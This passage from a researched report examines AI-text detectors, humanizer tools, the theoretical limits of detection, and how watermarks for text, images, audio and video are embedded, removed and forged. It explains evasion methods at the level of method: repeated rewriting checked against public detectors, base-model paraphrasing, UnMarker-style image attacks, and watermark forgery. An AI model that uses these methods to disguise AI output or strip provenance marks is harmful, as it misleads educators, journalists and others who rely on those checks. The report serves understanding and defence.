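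Many of these changes are harmless. Most involved quotation marks, and most of the quotations were sample phrases, such as lines to use when asking for a promotion, rather than anyone's actual words. The program also counted "twenty years" as a change from "two decades". An AI system audited a sample of the results and agreed with 26 of the 31 changes the program had flagged. When Wang and colleagues counted only numbers and names, the tools still altered at least one in 11% to 58% of the texts that contained any. Undetectable AI did so in 6 of 19 texts.

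Wang and colleagues found no reliable sign of a trade-off between evading detectors and keeping the facts straight. Undetectable AI was the worst at evading the detectors, yet it altered details in 11 of the 20 texts. A customer therefore can't assume that a tool with a poor record of evasion will keep the facts intact. Whichever tool she picks, she has to check the result against the original, which adds to the work of humanizing. She may also have to shorten it, because the texts in Karr's study grew from an average of 180 words to 229.

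Rewriting can even make a text easier to detect. Wang and colleagues had AI models rewrite 92 passages of American government prose in a stereotypically polished style, then ran the drafts through a free humanizer. Binoculars, the detector that relies on how predictable the words are, separated the human originals from the AI drafts with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. After humanizing, the AUROC rose to 0.65. On drafts by the newest models it was 0.37, meaning Binoculars usually rated the AI version as more human than the original.

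Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers, did much better when the researchers asked it who had produced each text. Its AUROC was 0.94 on the drafts and 0.86 after humanizing. But at a threshold of 0.5 it classified 24% of the human originals as AI, which is too many for a school to use it at that threshold. The same rewrite made the text look more human to Jev and less human to Binoculars. Evading the detector on a humanizer's own website is therefore weak evidence that a text will evade the one a professor uses.

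### Images, audio and video

Detectors for images, audio and video perform far worse outside the laboratory, even when nobody has tried to evade them. The broadest test is Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of images, audio and videos that circulated on social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUROC on this material, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. A detector with a nearly perfect AUROC in the laboratory would do no better than chance after losing half of it.

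More recent tests have found the same weakness in video. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) collects more than 50,000 clips, including material from TikTok and YouTube, that cover 26 methods of forgery. Detectors that scored up to 99.6% on FaceForensics++, a standard laboratory dataset, did much worse on these clips. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports a smaller drop for one detector, from about 99% on laboratory datasets to 80% to 81% on WildDeepfake, a set of face videos from the internet.

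*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven conventional video detectors on AI-generated crisis footage and matching real videos. Their average AUROC was 0.51 to 0.57 for open-source video generators and 0.44 to 0.54 for closed ones. With false positives held at 5%, the detectors caught 6.0% to 7.5% of the videos from open-source generators and 2.8% to 6.4% of those from closed ones. Flagging 5% of all videos at random would catch 5% of the fakes, so these detectors would be almost useless to a newsroom checking footage of an earthquake or a war.

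Commercial detectors do better, at least on still images. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes collected from social media. A few commercial tools separated real from fake images fairly well, but several of those were much worse on video. *VendorBench-100* (2026) recommends reporting both a detector's accuracy and how often it declines to give a verdict, because a detector can look very accurate if it answers only the easy cases.

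Even an imperfect image detector may be better than human judgment. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. An insurer that reviews photographs of dented cars can therefore benefit from a detector that is 85% accurate, provided that it inspects flagged cars rather than automatically refusing the claims.

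Detectors do worse outside the laboratory partly because platforms compress and resize uploaded files, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors use. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark by the identity-verification company Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. A student usually has to buy or find a tool to disguise an essay, whereas a platform's processing may help disguise a fake video for free. People therefore have less reason to pay for evasion in video than in text.

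A bank that screens its own phone line has an easier task than a social network, because it knows how the line distorts sound and can train its detector on real calls. But the audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024 is two years old, and voice cloning has improved since then. Before paying for a detector, the bank would need to test it on current voice clones played over its own line.

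## The theoretical limits of detection and the race between updates

Detection rates rise and fall as detector and humanizer vendors update their products, but the difference between human and AI writing sets a mathematical limit on how well any detector can work from the content alone. If people and AI models wrote in exactly the same way, no such detector could tell their texts apart.

### How much human and AI writing overlap

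Total variation distance (TV) measures the difference between two probability distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an essay could open in only three ways. People open with a story 50% of the time, a question 30% and a definition 20%, while a chatbot's figures are 40%, 30% and 30%. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, and TV is half their sum, or 0.1. A detector that uses only the opening does best by flagging definitions, which catches 30% of the chatbot's essays and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones. The gap between those two rates equals the TV, and no detector can achieve a larger gap.

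The real calculation covers every possible text instead of three openings. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used it to put a ceiling on the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV, or 100%, whichever is lower. Averaging that ceiling over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula. If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than the 0.5 of random guessing. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives a related formula. If half of the texts are AI-generated, even the best possible detector misclassifies (1 − TV)/2 of all texts.

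| TV | Best possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at 1% false positives | Lowest possible error if half the texts are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |
| 0.97 | 0.9996 | 98% | 1.5% |

A university that wants to catch 90% of AI-generated essays with 1% false positives therefore needs a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better models would imitate people more closely, which would lower TV and make detection harder. As evidence, they estimated the TV between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, and found that it was lower for the larger models. There are too many possible texts to measure TV directly, so the researchers sorted tokens into five groups and compared the order in which the groups appeared. Grouping tokens can hide differences between texts but can't create them,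 so the true TV could be much higher and need not fall with model size. In addition, OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict web text, whereas today's chatbots get further training that changes how they write.

### Many texts from the same source

Small differences add up over many texts. Suppose a habit of style appears in 55% of AI-written posts and 45% of human ones, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1. One post reveals very little. But in 500 independent posts, a bot would show the habit about 275 times and a person about 225 times. A detector that flags every account showing it more than 250 times would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

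This is the reply that Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, made to the claim that detection is impossible. If n texts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between the human and AI collections is:

TV for n texts = 1 − exp(−n × I + o(n))

Here I is the Chernoff information, which is above zero whenever the two distributions differ, and o(n) is a correction that grows more slowly than n. The distance therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast. The paper's main theorem states that if the TV for one text is δ, reaching an AUROC of ε takes on the order of (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)) texts. Halving δ quadruples the number of texts needed. That rate fits cases like the one above, where people and bots have the same habits at slightly different frequencies. If 10% of a bot's posts contained a phrase that no person would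 write, TV would also be 0.1, but 44 posts would give a 99% chance of finding the phrase.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea with a classifier that used only word counts. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source.

The theorem assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. This holds reasonably well for posts from a social media account that a bot has always run. It fails for the sentences of a single essay, which share a topic and a plan, so each new sentence adds less evidence than an independent text would. A second theorem allows for this dependence, and the stronger the dependence, the more text detection requires. The assumption also fails when a student wrote 39 essays herself and generated the fortieth, and pooling all 40 would hide the generated one.

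Relying on people's writing histories creates another problem. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, because a schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language all write differently. If a student's natural style resembles a chatbot's, a detector that pools her essays could become more and more confident, wrongly, that a chatbot wrote them.

### How close detectors are to the limit

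For text that comes straight from a chatbot, the theoretical limit hardly matters at present. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. The gap between those rates can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text, so TV must be about 0.97 or more on this material. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a prompt, caught the same share with one false positive.

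AI models have also become better at detection as they have improved, contrary to what one might have expected in 2023. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same 860 documents and asked who had written the prose. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. This doesn't prove that the total variation distance between human and AI writing has risen, because a detector can improve even while the upper limit on its performance falls. But the writing of today's chatbots can clearly still be distinguished from people's.

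The limit matters much more for lightly edited text. In one benchmark, the lightest AI edits changed a median of 2% of the words. A person could easily have written the result, so future detectors are unlikely to identify such texts reliably.

Humanized text often escapes detection while it is still easy to distinguish from human writing. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) had AI models rewrite scientific abstracts using a prompt optimised for evasion. Pangram caught 96.0% of the ordinary AI versions but only 27.0% of the evasive ones. However, a small classifier that the researchers trained on matching examples separated AI from human text almost perfectly, even from a single sentence. The rewritten abstracts therefore still contained plenty of evidence of AI authorship that Pangram did not yet detect. Ren and colleagues warn that this evidence may diminish if human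 and AI writing converge.

### Why base models look human

Detectors do well on chatbot text partly because of how AI companies train chatbots. A company first trains a base model to predict the next token in a vast amount of mostly human text. It then tunes the model with examples and feedback until it follows instructions. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B continue human-written passages from their first sentence. GPTZero gave the base model's continuations an average 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. For the tuned version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) similarly found that tuned models' text was less like human writing and triggered detectors more often.

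Vendors could probably narrow this gap by training on base-model text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on text from both kinds of model, which classified base-model text with 97.33% accuracy. The collection contained only 600 texts, so this is weak evidence about commercial use. Vendors have had little reason to train on base-model text, because a base model continues text instead of following instructions and is therefore a poor tool for writing an essay.

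Xu and colleagues showed how to use base models to disguise AI-generated text. They lightly trained the models on 11,757 pairs of texts to turn AI paraphrases back into the human originals, then ran AI-generated texts through them ten times. Each round made the texts look more human but changed their meaning more. One news story, about police officers who built a "crime scene" sandcastle, went from 0% to 100% human on both detectors. The rewriting also moved an event from 2016 to November 2018 and added a police quotation that was not in the original. The AI model used to judge how well the meaning had been preserved still gave the story 9 out of 10.

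AI providers have little to gain from evasion itself. Tuning turns a base model into a product people will pay for, so a provider would lose far more by skipping it than it could earn from customers who want to avoid detectors. But many customers would like prose that sounds less like a chatbot's. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* reports that changing a tuned model's internal representations made its text harder to detect while keeping it about as relevant and coherent. A provider that did this to improve its model's style would also make detectors less effective.

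Humanizer vendors profit directly from the gap, and they can download open base models for free. A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can make evasion harder. When Xu and colleagues applied their method to GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the detectors still flagged most of the results. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds its own training, but they could not check.

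### How the two sides respond to each other

Each time a detector vendor retrains against a popular humanizer, the humanizer vendor has a reason to change its product again. Turnitin released an update against AI paraphrasing in July 2024 and another against humanizers in August 2025. Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* quotes Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, as saying that humanizers leave "a statistical trace that can be learned and detected".

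When announcing Pangram 3.2 in February 2026, Thai wrote that a wider variety of humanizers had appeared in recent months. Public leaderboards speed up the race between humanizers and detectors. Wang and colleagues describe two that publish the rewritten texts and the detectors' scores each month, so humanizer vendors can see which rivals evade detection and detector vendors can see which tools to retrain against.

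Detectors can also fall behind when nobody is trying to evade them. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's output as AI-generated or AI-assisted, although it had detected older models' output almost perfectly. The model card *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) lists better detection of GPT-5.4 and later models among that version's improvements.

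*DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) compares the race between detection and evasion to cybersecurity and to the contest over social media bots, which dates back to 2010. Neither contest has a permanent solution, but defenders can still help by finding weaknesses early and retraining. The need for regular updates suits companies that sell subscriptions, because a university with last year's detector and a student with last year's humanizer both have a reason to keep paying.

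### Why the evader has the easier task

Ren and colleagues describe detection as a game in which the vendor moves first, releasing a detector that stays fixed until the next update, and evaders can adapt to it immediately. Suppose a detector catches 95% of a humanizer's rewrites. A student who submits the first rewrite has a 5% chance of getting through. If she can run each rewrite through the detector before submitting, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, she will need 20 attempts on average and has a 90% chance of success within 45. At the price of programmatic access to Pangram 4, checking a 1,000-word essay 20 times costs $10. Real attempts are less independent, because a humanizer may fail on the same essay for the same reason every time.

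Beating a good detector can still take skill. A journalist at Indicator tried to fool Pangram in an audit of 2,154 samples and was "relatively impressed" with how well it held up.

A student needs to evade detection only once, but a vendor has to avoid false alarms on every kind of human writing. Masrour and colleagues report false positive rates for Pangram 3.3 of 0.01% on biomedical papers and 0.49% on poetry. Pangram found that its overall false positive rate fell after that update but rose slightly on human writing that had gone through Google Translate. Detectors can fail badly on unfamiliar writing. One of Thorat and Caines's classifiers did well on student essays from their own dataset but wrongly flagged at least 91% of the human essays in another collection. A version trained with a different objective flagged only 0.66%.

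Retraining detectors against humanizers is riskier because people also rewrite their own work with software. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set the thresholds of nine open detectors so that each flagged 1% of human documents, then altered those documents. Paraphrasing raised the share flagged to 14% for Binoculars and 20% for a version of Fast-DetectGPT, while inserting invisible characters raised it to 62% for Binoculars. A vendor therefore can't treat signs of rewriting as proof that AI wrote the original.

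Human writing also changes over time. Ren and colleagues trained an existing statistical method on abstracts from 2010, and it estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true share was close to zero. Vendors need recent human writing to avoid such errors, but they can no longer assume that a person wrote a recent text. They may have to pay people to write and find ways to make sure those people don't use AI, while evaders have no comparable expense.

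Building an evasion tool can be cheaper than testing it. Xu and colleagues used about 300 hours of GPU time and $200 of OpenAI's services. Their checks with GPTZero and Pangram would have cost about $11,000 at list prices, but both companies gave them free access for research.

### What vendors can do after submission

A student can't change an essay after submitting it, but a vendor can keep improving its detector. A university could run this year's theses through a detector from 2028, which no student can test against today. The prospect of re-scanning should deter people most when a text stays on record and a penalty can come late, as with a thesis, a journal article or a book. It does nothing about a fake review that has already sold the product. Re-scanning also creates new false alarms. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai et al., 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%,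 which would mean about 41 wrongly flagged essays in an archive of a million human-written ones. Some of those writers would no longer have drafts or notes to defend themselves with.

A vendor can also compare submissions with each other. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on known human texts and a batch of submissions of unknown origin, requiring it to pass the human texts while flagging as many submissions as it could. This works because texts from the same humanizer resemble one another, even when each looks human by itself. The method caught 93.3% of the adversarial abstracts, compared with Pangram's 27.0%, and training took about 20 minutes on a single GPU.

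Turnitin receives enough essays to use such a method, but a professor with one small class may not. The method would also make a student's result depend partly on what other students submitted, which would be hard to justify at a misconduct hearing.

### The detection dilemma

The student who checked 45 versions of her essay could do so only because she had access to the detector. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) argues that deepfake detection becomes easier to circumvent as it becomes more accessible. This problem is especially awkward for companies that sell text detectors, because they earn money by giving people access and can't easily distinguish a teacher checking an essay from a student testing a humanizer. According to The Decoder, Pangram's monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 in June 2026.

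Keeping a detector private gives only partial protection. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) used one detector's scores to guide a paraphraser, which reduced detection rates for all eight detectors in the test more than ordinary paraphrasing did. But success against free detectors doesn't always carry over to commercial ones. When Xu and colleagues tested StealthRL, a paraphraser that other researchers had optimised against open-source detectors, it achieved little against GPTZero or Pangram. Vendors therefore have some reason to restrict access, but restrictions are hard to enforce. Moorhouse and Jia found shops reselling university detectors. Higher prices also discourage repeated testing, but honest customers pay them too.

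General-purpose AI models make access even harder to control. Desai and colleagues calculate that checking 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. On 1,000 recent news articles, the leading models' labels matched Pangram's 93% to 98% of the time. An evader could therefore use a chatbot as a cheap stand-in for a restricted detector, though Pangram might still flag a humanized text that the chatbot misses. Buyers can also switch to chatbots, and if enough do, detector vendors will have less money for retraining.

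## How watermarks work and how they are removed

AI providers add watermarks deliberately, so detecting one doesn't depend on accidental differences between human and AI writing. Only software with the provider's key can look for the watermark, so an evader can't use a general-purpose chatbot as a stand-in for the detector. But people can erase a watermark by changing the content, and they may be able to add one to work that no AI made.

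### A text watermark step by step

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that later researchers have often used for comparison. Suppose a chatbot is writing a student's essay and has written "The treaty ended the". Software combines the last word with a secret key and uses the result to split the model's vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a "green" list and a "red" list. It raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount before the model picks the next word, and it makes a new split for each word after that. Both lists usually contain many suitable words, so the essay reads normally, but it ends up with more green words than chance would produce.

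The detector needs the key but not the language model. It recreates the lists, counts the green words and calculates:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words (treating each word as one token), g is the number of green words, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone who doesn't know the lists would use about γT green words. The denominator is the standard deviation of that writer's green count, so z measures how many standard deviations g lies above what chance would produce.

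If γ is 0.5 and the essay has 200 words, a human writer would use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.1. An essay with 140 green words has a z of 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text would exceed by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

Now suppose the student rewrites the second half herself. The first 100 words still include about 70 green ones, and her own 100 include about 50. The total falls to 120 and z falls to 2.8, so the detector misses the essay. Scattered changes weaken the watermark more, because each word determines the lists for the next one. If she replaced half of the words at random, only about a quarter of the essay's words would be original and follow an original word. The essay would then have about 110 green words and a z of 1.4.

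Longer texts are harder to clean. For a given share of green words, z grows with the square root of the length:

| Share of words that are green | Words needed for z to reach 4 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 80% | 45 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |

The half-rewritten essay, with 60% green words, would therefore reach the threshold if it were 400 words long.

The table also shows why short answers carry weak marks. An answer of 15 words can't reach the threshold even if every word is green. Computer code and fixed phrases carry weak marks too, because they often leave the model little choice of word. After "Barack", a model will almost certainly write "Obama", whichever list the name is on.

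Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme by having a language model continue about 500 news articles for 200 tokens each. The continuations contained 160 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. When the researchers excluded the quarter of the texts with the most predictable wording, it caught all the rest. The texts it missed were often near-copies of human writing that the model had memorised.

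The false positive rate doesn't depend on whether a person's English resembles a chatbot's, because the lists are random. This is a major advantage over the early detectors that flagged so many TOEFL essays. However, the calculation assumes that each word is separate evidence. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name 50 times gains 50 green words from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that this may not be enough, because some phrases are much more common than others in ordinary writing. A vendor would need to check the promised false positive rate on real human texts.

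### How Google's version differs

Raising the scores of green words means the model produces some words it otherwise wouldn't, which can make the writing worse. Google's SynthID-Text avoids this by choosing among candidate words the model has already generated. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) calls this method tournament sampling.

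In a tournament with three rounds, the model draws eight candidates for the next word according to its usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. A function based on the secret key and the previous four tokens gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher number advances, with ties settled at random. The second and third rounds use new functions, and the last candidate left becomes the next word. Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds. To check a text, the detector calculates the numbers its words would have received and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5 and marked text slightly more.

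The functions assign zeros and ones at random, so each word keeps the probability that the model gave it when averaged over many random seeds. To test whether users noticed a difference, Dathathri and colleagues watermarked a random share of live responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by no more than 0.02 percentage points between marked and unmarked text, which was within chance. In a separate test on a smaller model, the watermark slowed text generation by 0.57%. A provider therefore can't easily cite speed or quality as a reason not to watermark.

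SynthID-Text still works only when the model has a choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training on human feedback can make their output less varied. The tuning that makes chatbot text easy for content-only detectors to recognise may therefore make it harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledge that paraphrasing by another language model weakens the watermark.

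### Images, audio and video

Google DeepMind (2023) trained two neural networks together for SynthID's image watermark, one to embed the mark and one to find it. It trained them to produce a mark that people can't see but that survives changes such as filters and compression. For audio, it converts the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time. It then adds the mark to the spectrogram and converts the result back into sound. For video, a provider can mark the individual frames.

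Other image watermarks, which researchers call semantic, change what the picture shows. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* describes one, TRW, which hides a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. The generator still draws a dog on a bike when asked, but the dog and bike look slightly different from those it would have drawn without the watermark. Semantic marks are harder to remove than marks in the fine detail because they affect the broad structure of the image.

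A small AI edit to a real photograph leaves little room for a watermark. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives the example of recolouring a small flower in the background, which may be too slight a change for SynthID to mark or detect.

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, compared how well marks in different media survive routine changes. They generated five items for each of four watermarks and made two altered versions of every item:

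| Watermark | Detected before changes | Detected after changes |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (Google) | 4 of 5 | Paraphrased: 0 of 5; summarised: 0 of 5 |
| AudioSeal (Meta) | 5 of 5 | Different speed: 0 of 5; added noise: 1 of 5 |
| PixelSeal, images (Meta) | 5 of 5 | Compressed: 5 of 5; added noise: 5 of 5 |
| VideoSeal (Meta) | 5 of 5 | Different speed: 5 of 5; added noise: 4 of 5 |

The samples are tiny, and the researchers had to use open models instead of the products that Google and Meta run. The text watermark was also weak. One unaltered text fell below the threshold of 0.52 and another only just reached it, so a small loss was enough to make the watermark undetectable. But the gap between text and images is large and fits the theory, since an image has far more room for a watermark. The audio result is more surprising, because Google says SynthID's audio watermark survives changes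 of speed, which defeated AudioSeal every time. Audio watermarks may therefore differ considerably between companies.

Provenance metadata fails for a different reason. Susser and colleagues point out that its cryptographic signature is meant to break if anyone alters the record, unlike a watermark, which is meant to survive alteration. The record is also stored beside the picture in the file, not in the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't copy it and a website may drop it when converting an upload to another format. Nemecek and colleagues quote industry's argument to Californian lawmakers that provenance data can disappear "for benign technical reasons".

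### The argument that every watermark can be removed

Engineers could make watermarks that survive more kinds of editing, but there may be a limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that nobody with realistic computing power can erase without making the content significantly worse. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

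The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed essay answers the question as well as the original did. The second is that she can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving the essay's quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good essay to almost any other. The changes don't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants a good mark for an essay on the French Revolution can use any essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points from the chatbot's.

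The proof relies on the watermark's low false positive rate. If the detector rarely flags an unmarked essay, only a small share of all possible good essays can count as marked. Suppose that share is 1 in 10,000. The attacker makes one small change after another and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the final essay no longer depends on the original, so the chance that it counts as marked is also about 1 in 10,000. The attacker doesn't need to have the key or know which watermark the provider used.

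The second assumption fails for questions with only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations, but a provider can't watermark an answer that leaves no choice. Zhang and colleagues argue that where good answers vary enough for a provider to add a watermark, they usually vary enough for an attacker to remove it. They also expect improvements in AI to favour attackers, because better models will be better judges of quality. Better models can also follow more detailed instructions, and each extra condition on an answer leaves the provider less freedom to watermark it.

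They tested the argument on three text watermarks, using Meta's Llama 2 to continue news articles. Repeated small changes lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6 for Kirchenbauer's scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a second and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third. All three averages ended below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, which is far higher than most schools would accept. GPT-4 then compared successfully altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. The average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight preference for the originals.

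The theorem leaves open how much time and money removal takes. In computer science, an attack is "efficient" if its running time doesn't grow too quickly as texts get longer, so an efficient attack can still be slow or expensive. The proof also assumes a perfect judge of quality, whereas a real attacker has to rely on an imperfect one. A student who lets software gradually turn an essay into a different one still has to check its facts and make sure she can explain its argument. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks can make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient.

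The value of removing a watermark also depends on how good the unwatermarked models are. A student who can get an equally good essay from one of them has no reason to pay for removal. If the watermarked model writes a better essay, removal is worth at most the value of the improvement to the student.

### How well removal works in practice

The most prominent recent attack on image watermarks is UnMarker, which Kassis and Hengartner presented at a security conference in 2025. They argue that an invisible mark that survives cropping and compression has to be in the overall pattern of coarse and fine variation across the image. UnMarker disturbs that pattern without knowing which watermark is present or having access to the provider's checker. They tested it on seven research watermarks, and the highest detection rate afterwards was 43%.

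UnMarker also cut the detection rate for Google's SynthID image watermark from 100% to about 21%, according to the United Nations University. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports only that the attack succeeded more than half the time on models including SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. Google may have strengthened SynthID since.

Kassis and Hengartner report that UnMarker preserves image quality better than earlier attacks, but *DeMark* (2026), which presents a rival attack, reports that UnMarker noticeably reduces quality and takes up to five minutes per image. The researchers ran UnMarker on an A100, a type of graphics chip found in data centres. If renting one costs $2 an hour, five minutes costs about 17 cents, or about 21 cents per successful removal at a success rate of 79%. That would hardly deter someone with a single fake photograph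 of a politician, but removing the watermarks from a million images would cost about $210,000 and take about 105,000 hours of computing.

General-purpose image models can now remove some watermarks too. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested several, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on images with the TRW watermark. Without cropping, GPT-4o removed the mark more effectively than UnMarker did. When UnMarker also cropped a tenth of each image, the detector found the watermark in only 18% of its results, compared with 56% of GPT-4o's. Even so, someone with no technical skill has a reasonable chance of removing the mark with a general-purpose model. If that model's provider watermarks its own images, however, the new version would lose one company's watermark and gain another's.

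Competitions have produced even higher success rates. The winning team in Erasing the Invisible, a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, reported removing 95.7% of the image watermarks with very little loss of quality. Contestants have a strong reason to spend time on each image, so their results show what a determined attacker can do, but a casual one would probably remove fewer watermarks.

Defenders are responding to particular attacks, much as detector vendors retrain against particular humanizers. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes defending against UnMarker by combining a watermark in an image's structure with one in its fine detail. But a provider can't recall images it has already released, so an attack that works next year will also work on images people saved this year. Detectors that analyse only the content avoid this problem, because vendors can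 run old essays through new versions.

Visible marks are the easiest to remove. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app in the autumn of 2025, every video carried a moving logo. Within days, websites were offering to erase it, as 404 Media reported that October. Software can fill in the area under a logo from the surrounding picture, and the user can see whether it worked. Removing the logo doesn't necessarily remove an invisible watermark or attached metadata, but most viewers never check for those, so a video without a logo looks to them as if it was made without AI.

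Google now lets users remove the visible watermarks from its AI content, so they no longer need such websites for that content. The invisible SynthID mark will remain, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026). Platforms and fact-checkers can still look for it, but ordinary viewers lose the only mark they could notice without effort.

In October 2026 Google released its SynthID detector for images and videos worldwide, so anyone can now look for the hidden mark (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). A newspaper can use it to check a suspicious photograph, but the person who faked the photograph can also use it to check whether the mark is gone. UnMarker's designers had assumed that attackers couldn't check their results, because providers restricted access to their detectors. With a public detector,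 an attacker whose first attempt fails can find out and try again. If each attempt had an independent 79% chance of success, two attempts would be enough 96% of the time.

### Marks on human work

Someone might also want to add a watermark to genuine content. A politician caught on camera could claim that the recording is a deepfake, and a forged AI watermark would seem to prove it. The low false positive rate makes such a forgery more convincing. A z-score of 6 means that the mark almost certainly didn't arise by chance, but it doesn't identify who put it there.

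Susser and colleagues explain that most current schemes use the same key to create and detect a mark, so anyone who obtains the detector's key can mark whatever they like. A provider can keep the key on its own servers and let the public submit files, as Google does, but users then have to trust the provider's answer. Researchers are trying to separate the two functions so that anyone can verify a mark but only the provider can make one. Susser and colleagues report theoretical results suggesting that such schemes are unlikely to be very robust.

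Forgers might also work out how to reproduce a watermark without its key. In 2026 a developer with the username Aloshdenny published code and claimed that it could strip SynthID, Google's watermark, from AI-generated images and add it to ordinary photographs. AI Productivity's *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered* reports that Google denied this. Both the anonymous developer's claim and the denial by Google, which sells the product, are weak evidence. An independent test using Google's current checker would be more useful.

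A watermark that survives editing can mislead people about who wrote a text, and the more editing it survives, the more room there is for misuse. Suppose someone adds a defamatory 20-word sentence to a chatbot's 200-word answer, in which 140 words are green. The new text has about 150 green words out of 220, and its z-score is still 5.4. The detector would correctly report the provider's watermark, and a reader could easily conclude that the chatbot wrote the defamatory sentence.

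Public checkers have also given doubtful results without any sign of forgery. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's detector had classified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Those people may have been mistaken, since someone can use an AI editing feature without realising it. But if the images were real, the detector produced false positives even though watermarks have a low false positive rate in theory.

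In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check a White House photograph in which an activist, Levy Armstrong, appeared to be crying. Gemini reported that the image contained a SynthID watermark, and the news site published a story saying that the White House had manipulated the photograph with Google's AI. When journalists repeated the check, Gemini gave different answers. A watermark test should give the same result every time, so the chatbot probably made an error in running the test or reporting its result. News organisations that rely on such a checker can't inspect the software, and they risk their reputation if it is wrong.

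### Measuring how much AI content circulates

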